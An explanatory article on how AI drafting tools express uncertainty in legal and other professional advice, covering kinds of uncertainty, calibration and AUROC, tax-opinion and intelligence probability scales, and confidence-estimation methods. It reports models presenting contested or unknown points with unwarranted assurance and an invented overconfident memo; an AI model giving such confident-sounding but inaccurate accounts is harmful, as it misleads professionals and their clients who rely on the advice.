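# How AI systems communicate uncertainty in professional advice, and whether practitioners act on it

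## What kinds of uncertainty does professional advice contain?

Professional advice is the opinion that a lawyer, doctor, accountant or valuer gives to someone who has a decision to make. Some of it is fact and much of the rest is estimate, forecast or interpretation, and a good adviser makes clear which parts are which. Many professionals now draft advice with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In law, *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites one survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% within a year, and a later one that put organisation-wide use at roughly 40% in 2026. LLMs often state settled and unsettled points in the same assured tone. A flag is a mark, phrase or number that identifies a statement as less certain than the rest. Whether an LLM can flag the right statements,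 and whether practitioners do anything differently when they see a flag, both depend on the kind of uncertainty involved.

The following memo is invented. A bakery bought an oven that kept failing, and its lawyer has asked an AI system whether the bakery should sue the supplier.

> The supplier delivered the oven on 3 March 2024, and the period for suing on the sale contract is four years. The bakery's lost profits are $240,000. The court will find the supplier liable. The clause excluding "consequential loss" does not bar recovery of lost profits. The supplier left two complaint emails unanswered and so accepted that the oven was defective, just as a customer who leaves an invoice unanswered accepts the debt.

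Suppose the following about the file. The lawyer has checked the delivery date against the delivery note and the four-year period against the statute. The profit figure is an extrapolation from two months of sales records, although the oven was out of use for five. No court has heard the case yet. Appellate courts in the state have read the same exclusion clause both ways. The memo's closing argument applies a rule about invoices to a situation that the rule may not fit. Someone who read only the memo could not tell any of this from its wording.

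### Five kinds of uncertainty

The four-year period is safe to rely on because the lawyer looked it up. Before that, it could have been wrong, and the sentence would have read just as well. A language model produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation based on patterns in the writing it was trained on. Grammar and legal phrasing recur throughout that writing, so the model almost always gets them right, but a particular date or section number may have appeared once or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that such training leads to some plausible falsehoods even when every training document is accurate. They argue that the usual tests make the problem worse by giving no credit for "I don't know". When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different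 wrong dates in three attempts. When uncertainty comes from a gap in the system's knowledge, the reader can resolve it by looking up the answer.

Looking things up will not resolve the uncertainty about the $240,000, because the missing information is in the bakery's books and somebody has to ask the client for it. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested how AI systems handle similar gaps in claims for unemployment benefit in Colorado. They wrote 250 questions and left out facts that an adjudicator would need in 56% of them. They gave four systems (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and Google's NotebookLM) the relevant statutes and official guidance, so ignorance of the law does not explain the errors. The systems were right on 84% to 90% of complete cases. On incomplete ones, they correctly withheld a decision only 15% of the time on average, ranging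 from 8% for Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM to 30% for GPT 5.2. Sonnet 4.5 denied the claim in 68% of the incomplete cases, none of which contained a disqualifying fact.

More detailed instructions, including one to hold back when facts were missing, raised GPT 5.2's score to 90% on the incomplete cases but lowered it from 85% to 68% on the complete ones. A procedure that listed every legal requirement and compared each with the stated facts reached 89% on both. The incomplete cases were made by deleting facts from complete stories. Gaps in real files are less clear, because the claimant and the employer contradict each other or nobody is sure whether a fact matters. Still, the experiment isolates a problem that a confidence score does not capture. Afane and colleagues distinguish calibration, which concerns how sure a system should be of its answer given the information available, from the prior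 question of whether there is enough information to answer at all.

Even with all five months of records, the damages figure would still be an estimate, because it compares actual sales with sales that never took place. The forecast of liability is uncertain because the outcome lies in the future. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) used 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states to test how accurate such forecasts can be. At each filing, a statistical model estimated the chances of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement from the record so far. The outcome it rated most probable was correct 61% of the time, while always predicting a plaintiff loss would have been correct in 44% of cases. When the model gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right in 95% to 97% of forecasts.

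Unlike the uncertainty caused by the bakery's missing books, this kind may remain after further investigation. More detailed information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts for predictable cases but added little for unpredictable ones. Forecasts also did not become more certain as the record grew, once Lera and colleagues allowed for the length of the case. Their results come from one model using public records, and the parties know things that never reach the record, so a better-informed forecaster could reduce some of the remaining uncertainty. A client facing an uncertain verdict still has to plan for a range of outcomes by setting money aside, deciding what settlement would be acceptable and considering whether the business would survive a loss.

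The exclusion clause raises a different difficulty. Even if the system and the lawyer had every relevant decision, the question would remain open because courts have answered it differently. The point is contested, meaning that competent professionals who know all the sources still disagree. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how models tend to mishandle terms with several legitimate readings by settling on one and presenting it as the answer. The paper separates ambiguity, where a term has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has blurred edges. "Consequential loss" can be both ambiguous and vague. Courts may disagree about whether it covers lost profits at all, and a court that has decided it covers only some of them must still decide whether those include the profit lost on a cancelled wedding order.

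Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer examples and arguments but do not measure how often this happens. They concede that people and institutions resolve ambiguity all the time. But when a court does so, it gives reasons under its own name, and the losing side can appeal. The lawyer who receives the memo's unqualified sentence about the clause misses an argument that the supplier's lawyer will certainly make. The proper response to a contested point is to argue for the reading that helps the client and prepare for the other one.

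The remaining argument, about the unanswered emails, could have a weak conclusion even if every premise is true, so the reader has to redo the reasoning to assess it. A customer who receives an invoice knows what sum the seller is claiming, so silence may fairly pass for agreement, but a supplier who receives a complaint may be silent because an engineer is still looking into it. Reasoning from similar cases can be sound. Lawyers do it constantly, and in the study by Lera and colleagues, the outcomes of similar earlier cases were the strongest predictor in the data. But the value of a comparison depends on how close it is, and the invoice case is not close to this one.

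Checking a draft takes a lot of work, and some of that work is hard to avoid. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the draft never mentions. A lawyer can check a quotation against the original, but somebody must redo the research to find a missing case, because nothing in the draft points to it.

### Why one confidence score is not enough

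A single number for the memo, or even one for each sentence, would not distinguish between these problems. If the exclusion clause and the damages figure were both marked "60%", the lawyer would not know whether to research the case law or ask the bakery for more information.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, found that confidence estimates also become less reliable when different sources of uncertainty mix. They built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, so that only the model's knowledge was in doubt, another had several right answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third lacked a detail needed to answer it. They ran 16 methods of estimating confidence on five models and scored each method by how well it ranked good answers above bad ones, with 1 for a perfect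 ranking and 0 for chance. Every method did worse when the questions involved more than gaps in the model's knowledge. Asking the model to state its own confidence, for instance, scored 0.61 on the single-answer questions, 0.26 on those with several right answers and 0.32 on the full mixture.

The methods for estimating uncertainty made opposite errors on questions with several good answers and questions with a missing detail. If a question has four equally good answers, a model that can produce all of them may give each a probability of 25%. A method that treats low probability as a sign of ignorance will then underrate a correct answer. When a question lacked a detail, the models rarely produced a request for clarification. Instead, they answered consistently under one interpretation, and the methods treated that consistency as a sign of confidence.

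Goloburda and colleagues used short factual questions and no reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer), so applying their results to a legal memo requires some inference. If the pattern carries over, a clause with two reasonable readings could score like a fact the system doesn't know, and a damages claim with three months of records missing could score like a fact it knows.

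### Calibration and discrimination

Even where there is only one kind of uncertainty, a confidence score can be accurate but useless, because it can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. Calibration means that stated confidence matches results, so about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

A system that marks each of 100 statements "80%" is perfectly calibrated if 80 of them are right, but its percentages don't help a lawyer choose which statements to check. A lawyer with time to check only 50 will find, on average, 10 of the 20 errors. Suppose a second system, also right on 80 of 100 statements, marks half of them 96% and the other half 64%. If 48 of the first half and 32 of the second are right, this system is also perfectly calibrated, but 18 of its 20 errors are in the half marked 64%,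 and the lawyer can find them by checking that half. If the second system had marked the halves 99% and 90% instead, the lawyer would still have known which half to check, but would have badly underestimated how many errors there were.

A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The system that says 80% every time has an AUROC of 0.5, and the one that divides its statements has 0.75. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found most values between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated system with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding less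 confident answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.

A model that states 80% confidence in every answer is only a slight exaggeration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three small open models answered the same set of questions ten times each and stated their confidence. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and the scores clustered at a few high values for both right and wrong answers. Training one of the models with a reward for accurate confidence improved its calibration but not its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The training had mostly shifted the cluster so that average confidence was closer to the model's accuracy. Anyone who judges a product by calibration alone could mistake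 that shift for progress in helping the lawyer tell which answers are wrong.

A general disclaimer, such as "This memo may contain errors; verify before relying on it," is like giving every claim the same confidence score. It applies equally to the delivery date and to the unanswered emails, so the reader can't tell which is less certain. Yona and colleagues make the same objection to a model that hedges every answer alike. Its hedging can match its overall error rate and still not show how likely any one answer is to be wrong.

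### Trust and reliance

Trust in an AI system is an attitude, the belief that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. One often occurs without the other. For example, a lawyer with a filing due at midnight may distrust a draft the system wrote and file it anyway.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting correct output is underreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance directly and argue that a questionnaire about trust cannot replace such measurements. Counting how often people follow the system is also not enough, since someone who blindly follows an accurate system will usually be right without judging its output. Williams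 uses two rates for a given tool and task: how often the person accepts correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. Both are needed because a lawyer who accepts all 100 statements in the example above scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, while one who throws the draft away scores the reverse. Only two of the 22 experiments involved people with expertise in the field or in AI. The other 20 used novices, so they are a poor basis for conclusions about lawyers or doctors.

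Professional rules govern conduct, so they also address reliance. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the specific task, and a lawyer may check less where earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams concludes that one accuracy figure for a whole tool cannot satisfy this standard, because a tool that summarises short documents well may produce poor arguments from long ones.

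The definition of appropriate reliance treats output as either right or wrong, which is too simple for parts of the bakery's memo. If the courts are divided on the exclusion clause, a lawyer who treats the question as settled is mistaken, whether she accepts the memo's reading or rejects it. Forecasts are hard to judge for a different reason. If the system had put the chance of liability at 70%, a loss at trial would not show that the figure was wrong, because only a long run of such forecasts could show that.

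## How do professionals already put uncertainty into words?

US tax advisers have a ranked set of phrases for how likely a position is to survive a challenge. They choose among them carefully because clients, insurers and the tax authority all attach consequences to the choice. A US tax lawyer giving an opinion on a provision as unsettled as the bakery's exclusion clause would not write that it "does not" bar recovery. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists also use ranked phrases, each with a published percentage range. Most lawyers outside tax describe the sources behind a statement and leave the reader to judge how likely it is to hold.

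### The levels of a US tax opinion

Clients commission a formal tax opinion for reassurance that a transaction will have the expected tax result, or as a defence if the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) disagrees. UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022) lists five levels of assurance, only one of which has an official percentage.

| Level | Number in the regulations | Number by convention | What it does for the client |
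|---|---|---|---|
| "Will" | None | 90% or more | Satisfies a contract that makes a deal conditional on a tax opinion |
| "Should" | None | 60% or more | Does the same where the law is too unclear for "will" |
| "More likely than not" | Over 50% | Over 50% | Helps individuals avoid penalties on tax shelters; usually enough for tax insurance |
| "Substantial authority" | None | About 40% | Avoids a 20% penalty on most positions without disclosure |
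| "Reasonable basis" | None | 20% to 33% | Avoids the same penalty on most positions if the taxpayer discloses them |

The 50% threshold comes from a federal penalty regulation, *Substantial understatement of income tax*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The regulation gives no number for substantial authority or reasonable basis, but it ranks both below "more likely than not", with substantial authority the higher of the two. Practitioners supply the other figures and do not always agree on them. *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion*, from the tax law firm Wood LLP, puts reasonable basis at one chance in three, while another of the firm's guides puts it at 20% or 25%. Practitioners agree more on substantial authority, which *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* also puts at about 40%.

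No statute defines "will" or "should" as used in tax opinions. Rothman (2011), in *Tax Opinion Practice*, says their meaning comes from a more or less common understanding among practitioners. He reads "will" as a conclusion with no material risk of being wrong. Advisers use "should" for a position that is well above "more likely than not" but has a real chance of failing. The word is an odd choice because the client needs a prediction, and "should" sounds like a view about what the law ought to be. Rothman considers it one of the least well-defined levels. "Should" opinions became common for corporate spin-offs after 2003, when the IRS stopped ruling in advance on whether a spin-off had a proper business purpose. Most advisers found that test too vague to write "will".

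The lower levels matter mainly because of penalties. If a taxpayer substantially understates the tax due, the regulation adds 20% to the underpayment, so an underpayment of $100,000 can cost a further $20,000. A position is left out of that calculation if it has substantial authority, or if it has a reasonable basis and the taxpayer has disclosed it to the IRS. The rules are stricter for tax shelters, which are arrangements whose principal purpose is to avoid tax. Disclosure does not help there, and an individual needs both substantial authority and a reasonable belief that the position is more likely than not correct. The individual may base that belief on an adviser's opinion, but only if the opinion "unambiguously states" that the chance of success is greater than 50%.

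A legal opinion does not always protect the client from penalties. *Taxpayer Civil Penalty Protection* (2008) discusses the hedge fund Long-Term Capital, which lost on penalties in 2004 despite having obtained legal advice that supported its tax position. The IRS's chief counsel commented that a legal opinion "is not a free pass".

According to The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, a tax preparer who takes an unreasonable position can owe a penalty of $1,000 or half the income from the work, whichever is greater. To avoid the penalty, the preparer generally needs substantial authority for the position, or a reasonable basis if the position is disclosed. A tax shelter position must be more likely than not to be correct. When judging whether a position meets these standards, the preparer can't count the chance that the IRS will never examine the return.

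Even the one level with a number can be hard to apply. Rothman says practitioners disagree about questions on which the authorities are almost evenly balanced. Some reason that either a proposition or its opposite must be more likely than not, so an adviser can always give an opinion one way or the other. Others, including Rothman, think some questions are too close to call and the honest answer is "I just don't know". He also imagines a transaction with three possible legal characterisations, at 30%, 30% and 40%, where the adviser may be quite sure which is the most likely but still be unable to call it "more likely than not".

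Insurers also use these opinion levels to decide which tax positions to cover. Foster (2021), in *Known Tax Exposures Insurable With Right Motivation*, reports that insurers once generally required a "should" opinion but now generally accept "more likely than not". One broker told a webinar that advisers generally won't give a "should" opinion on factual matters. The bakery's lawyer could similarly decline to give an opinion that confident on the damages figure.

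### Reasoned opinions, citation signals and case symbols

Lawyers on financing deals also write opinion letters, and readers can infer something about the risk from a letter's form. The lawyer can state the conclusion in a sentence when the law is clear, but writes a "reasoned" opinion when it isn't, setting out the authorities and explaining why a court should reach the stated result. Lawyers do this, for example, on whether a bankruptcy court would treat a sale of assets as a disguised loan. Rothman notes a similar pattern in tax, where "will" opinions often leave out the analysis because there is little to argue about.

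In memos and briefs, American lawyers put short signals in front of citations. A citation with no signal means that the source directly supports the statement before it. "See" means that the support takes a small step of inference, "cf." that the source supports a different but comparable proposition, and "but see" that it supports the opposite conclusion. If the bakery's memo had cited one appellate decision for its reading of the exclusion clause and added "but see" before another, the lawyer would have known at once that the point was unsettled. Likewise, "cf." before the invoice case would have shown her that the argument about the unanswered emails relied on a comparison.

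Legal databases attach symbols to cases. On Westlaw, a red flag means that a decision is no longer good law on at least one point, and a yellow flag means that later courts have treated it unfavourably without overruling it. Shepard's, the equivalent service on Lexis, uses a red stop sign and a yellow triangle for similar warnings. Lawyers can use these symbols to see which cases to check, but a red flag may concern a procedural ruling that is irrelevant to their question, and a case with no symbol may still be a poor match for the client's facts.

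### Fixed scales in intelligence and climate science

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, came to favour a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty after his office wrote in 1951 that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He later proposed that "probable" should mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" 93%, give or take about 6.

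*ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence analysts to choose from seven levels of likelihood. *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) gives the ranges as "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts should also note what causes the uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, and explain how far a judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should identify developments that would change the judgment.

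The directive separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgment. Earlier estimates often did not distinguish the two. Saylor's *Looking at the Fine Print* criticises an estimate in which analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran would not be able to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. The analysts described their confidence without stating a likelihood, so "will not" implied certainty about the future. The US National Intelligence University lists the flawed 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons among those that used confidence language without explaining it.

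The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, also separates confidence from likelihood. It rates confidence from "very low" to "very high" according to the evidence and how far it agrees. It expresses likelihood in terms such as "virtually certain" (99–100%), "very likely" (90–100%), "likely" (66–100%) and "about as likely as not" (33–66%). Most of these ranges overlap, so a result with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely".

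The scales also conflict. An event with an 85% probability is "very likely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "likely" to an IPCC author. A tax position with a 52% chance of success is "more likely than not" to succeed, which may save the client a penalty, but an intelligence analyst would call the same odds "roughly even". A system that advises on several kinds of question therefore cannot assume that readers will apply the right scale.

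### How readers translate the words

Individuals use probability words consistently, but they differ from one another. In 1985, the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten had 32 people rank and compare 19 probability phrases on three occasions. Each person's ranking stayed fairly stable, but the rankings varied between people. A lawyer who always means the same thing by "probable" may therefore not realize that her client understands it differently.

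When 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers answered a questionnaire, they broadly agreed on the uses of "likely" and "probable", of stronger phrases and of expressions such as "slight chance". They did not agree on "possible" or on a wide variety of verb forms. This is awkward for legal writing, which relies heavily on "a court may find" and "it is possible that". Dhami (2018) warns that misreadings can also accumulate when analysts build on each other's reports, and a law firm runs the same risk when a junior's memo becomes a partner's letter and then a board paper.

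Readers can misinterpret a probability phrase even when a published scale defines it. Budescu and colleagues tested IPCC statements on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. People who saw only the words took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Those who saw the numerical range beside each phrase came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished better between the terms.

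Where the numerical range appears also affects how people read a probability term. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues reported an experiment in 2019 in which 924 people interpreted statements using the ICD 203 terms. With no guidance, their readings matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. With the range in brackets after each phrase, the figure rose to 66%, though about a third of readings still missed it. A table that readers could click to open, or a box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the phrase, did not substantially improve the match.

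Patients can greatly overestimate a risk when it is described in words. In 2004, Peter Knapp and colleagues asked 120 heart patients about a drug's side effects. Those who read that constipation was "common" put the chance at about 34% on average. Those who read the actual rate of 2.5% also overestimated it, but by far less, at about 8%.

These experiments measured how people understood a phrase, and most participants were members of the public or patients. Tax lawyers who regularly work with "should" opinions presumably agree more closely on what the word means, but their clients lack that experience, much as the patients did with "common".

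### Words or numbers?

The case for using words instead of numbers is strongest when nobody knows enough to justify a number. In *Definition of Reasonable Basis* (1998), the IRS declined to attach a percentage to the reasonable basis standard. Several commentators had supported leaving it out because they feared a number would lead people to apply the standard mechanically. The IRS also declined to rank the reporting standards formally, arguing that a ranking would shift attention from the taxpayer's duty to work out the correct tax to the odds of winning in court. However, the document still gives readers a partial ranking by describing substantial authority as stricter than reasonable basis.

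Words can also convey things that a probability alone cannot. The phrase "substantial authority", for example, describes the state of the law. A position has substantial authority when the weight of the sources supporting it is substantial in relation to the weight of those against it, and the regulation allows both sides of the same question to have it.

A reader cannot check the accuracy of a phrase that has no agreed range. If an adviser gives 100 opinions that a position "should" survive and 70 of the positions do, a client who takes the word to mean 60% will be satisfied, but one who takes it to mean 90% will feel misled. A stated percentage would let the client compare two advisers or work out whether a settlement offer is worth taking. Lawyers may or may not be able to produce good percentages, but errors in a percentage are easier to detect than errors in a phrase.

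Numbers and words can appear in the same sentence. A memo could give a numerical range for the outcome and explain the reasons in words, as ICD 203 in effect requires of analysts. It would be a mistake to put a number on something that is not a forecast, such as the fact that appellate courts have read a clause both ways.

### What an AI system can borrow

A developer could copy many of these practices directly. The system could use a short list of likelihood terms and print the probability range after each one in the text, since readers in Wintle's experiment gained little from a table they had to open. It could explain why it is uncertain each time it flags uncertainty, as intelligence analysts are supposed to do. It could also use lawyers' citation signals and say when a question is too close to call, as Rothman would.

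An AI system can copy these terms more easily than the shared understanding behind them. Tax advisers learn what "should" means from colleagues and from the deals they work on. Intelligence agencies teach their standards, and ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as amended, requires annual training for analysts. A language model's training data includes "should" in tax opinions, but also in recipes and parking notices, where it means something else. Developers have to test whether the model's hedges track its chance of being right. They could give each term a meaning by publishing how often statements that use it turn out to be correct. That would work better for facts that someone can look up than for legal positions, because many legal positions never reach a court.

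An AI system also lacks a professional's liability for bad advice. Field, a law professor, argues that a tax opinion works partly as insurance, because the lawyer conditionally agrees to cover some of the client's loss if the advice fails. The client keeps much of the risk, because they have to show that the lawyer fell below the professional standard of care, and careful drafting protects the lawyer further. Still, an adviser who writes "should" too freely may have to compensate the client, which is a reason to be careful with the word. If the bakery's lawyer signs a memo in which an AI system wrote "should", she is giving that opinion as her own and needs to have reached it herself.

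## How can a model estimate whether its answer is right?

Before a system can print "likely (55–80%)" beside a sentence in the bakery's memo, it must estimate the chance that the sentence is right. A developer can get this estimate by using the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, asking the model for a number, comparing several answers to the same question, or having a second model check the answer. A newer method uses a decision model, which returns a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on short questions with one right answer, so the results are only a rough guide to how well they would work on a legal memo.

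### Probabilities of the generated words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. Three tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.73, but twenty come to 0.12, even though no part of the longer answer is less certain. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) describes the usual correction, which takes the Nth root of the product for an answer of N tokens, so that both answers score 0.9. Some later methods also give more weight to the tokens that matter most, such as "four" in "the period for suing on the sale contract is four years".

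This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway, but providers of closed models often don't release them. The score also depends on wording. A model could write "four years", "48 months" or "until March 2028", and the probability would be split among the three phrasings even though they give the same answer.

Binz and colleagues note that retrieved text can raise a model's confidence without making its answer more likely to be right. If a search finds only one of the conflicting appellate decisions on the exclusion clause, the model may repeat that court's reading with very high word probabilities, which would show only that the memo matches the decision. To address this, they compute the probabilities of the same answer with and without the retrieved text, then pass both sets to a small model trained to predict whether the answer is correct. On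 questions about pictures, this method reached an average AUROC of 0.88. But the small model has to learn from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, and the results were mixed when they applied it to a language model other than the one it was trained on.

Word probabilities also become less reliable during the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), raw models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but this training worsens their calibration even when it makes their answers more accurate.

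### Asking the model for a number

A developer who can't see the word probabilities can prompt the model to include a confidence estimate with its answer. This works with any model and takes a few extra words. A variant called P(True) uses a second call to give the model its finished answer and have it estimate the probability that the answer is true.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence and P(True) both did well in a small test. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answered the same 99 trivia questions, after one with a disputed answer was dropped. Confidence stated with the answer had an AUROC of 0.94 for Sonnet and 0.96 for DeepSeek, well above the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in most earlier work. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.96 for Sonnet and 0.92 for DeepSeek. But Sonnet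 made only eight errors and DeepSeek nine, so one or two different mistakes could have changed these figures considerably.

The wording of the request affected the model's stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and varied how they asked for confidence, for example by asking how likely the answer was to be wrong. The stated probability moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. If a law firm had a lawyer check every statement rated below 80%, a small edit to the prompt could change which statements the lawyer saw.

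In separate work, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that assistants are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated percentage may reflect how people write about confidence more than any measurement inside the model. The percentage can still be useful if it separates right answers from wrong ones, but a developer has to test whether it does.

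Such a test needs a reliable answer key. The trivia key listed ten Grand Slam titles for Jimmy Connors, so a model that correctly answered eight was marked wrong. After Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%. Without the check, several confident correct answers would have looked like overconfidence. An answer key for legal questions would be harder to correct, because lawyers could disagree about the right answers.

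### Sampling several answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with enough randomness that the answers can differ, and see whether they agree. Comparing the text alone would treat "four years" and "48 months" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, a method that Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues published in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning and then measures how widely they are spread across the groups:

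H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the total probability in group i. A developer without access to word probabilities can estimate it by counting the answers in each group. Suppose the developer asks a model ten times for the limitation period for the bakery's claim. If all ten answers mean four years, the entropy is 0. If eight mean four years and two mean six, it is 0.50. If all ten give different periods, it is 2.30.

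Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them takes more. The resulting entropy score also isn't a probability, so a lawyer can't tell from a score of 0.50 how often such answers are wrong. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) convert a similar score into a probability with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to questions with known answers. Platt scaling leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. Conformal prediction also uses cases with known answers, but it turns scores into sets or ranges of answers.

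Sampling more answers does not expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each trivia question and counted how many matched the first. This count distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.79 for Sonnet and 0.77 for DeepSeek. All three extra answers repeated the original mistake for two of Sonnet's eight errors and four of DeepSeek's nine. Full semantic entropy might have done better, because three samples give a coarse measure and Meyer and colleagues compared the text of short answers instead of grouping them by meaning.

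Missing facts can produce the same false agreement, as they did when Goloburda and colleagues tested incomplete questions. Likewise, if a model learned from law reports that mostly favour one reading of the exclusion clause, ten drafts of the bakery's memo could all present that reading as settled.

### A second model as checker

A separate model can read the question and the answer and estimate whether the answer is right. This checker doesn't need access to the first model's probabilities, and it can be small and inexpensive to run. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a checker trained to predict whether other models' answers are correct. The checker had an AUROC of 0.87 on 1,718 text answers. Across the paper's benchmarks, it did better on the hardest (0.84) than on the easiest (0.72), where errors are scarce. The weaker result matters for a lawyer using an accurate drafting tool, because she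 most needs help finding the occasional mistake.

Checkers can also raise false alarms. In a second experiment, Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for five facts about each of 20 people. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the facts with each person's Wikipedia article and marked 20 facts as contradicted. The researchers reviewed those 20 and agreed with the checker on only five.

Using a different model to check an answer makes a repeated mistake less likely, but both models may have learned the same misconception from similar writing. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites a study in which a stronger model could repeat the confident errors of the model it was meant to correct.

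### Decision models

The company TypeSafe released Jev, the first commercial "System One" decision model, on 15 September 2026. "System One" comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. A user sends Jev some text, a question and a list of possible answers, with definitions if needed. Jev returns a probability for each answer and no explanation.

*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) sets out the basic calculation. The model gives each option a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the bakery's lawyer pastes in an appellate decision and asks whether the court allowed recovery of lost profits, with the options "yes", "no" and "did not decide". Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of 67%,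 24% and 9%.

Jev can choose among up to 255 options and answer several questions about the same text at once. TypeSafe reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and charges $0.042 per million input tokens, so checking every sentence of a memo would cost very little. The company says it trains Jev with "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" but has not published the training data, the reward or the model's design.

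The approach has many predecessors, and other developers soon released open versions. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers released in the nine days after Jev and found no evidence that the fixed-option format itself improves accuracy over reading the same option probabilities from an ordinary language model. In one comparison they describe, a small language model trained to write its answer had an AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.972 for a version built as a decision model. The two were equally well calibrated after adjustment.

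The "confidence" figure that these products return alongside the probabilities is easy to misread. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives Jev's formula, in which K is the number of options:

confidence = (highest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

When Jev gives three options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, it reports a confidence of 0.40, even though it puts the chance that its answer is right at 60%. According to *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), four smaller decision models use a formula based on entropy. They would report 0.18 for the same probabilities. A lawyer should therefore look at the probability of the chosen option, and a firm that sets a threshold on the confidence figure can't use the same threshold for another product.

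Several independent tests found Jev's probabilities accurate on average. Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If 60 answers at 90% confidence are right 85% of the time, and 40 answers at 60% confidence are right 75% of the time, the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 percentage points, or 0.09. When Jev had to choose the better of two AI answers, its ECE was 0.019, the lowest of any model in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026). *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.045 for Jev on questions involving images.

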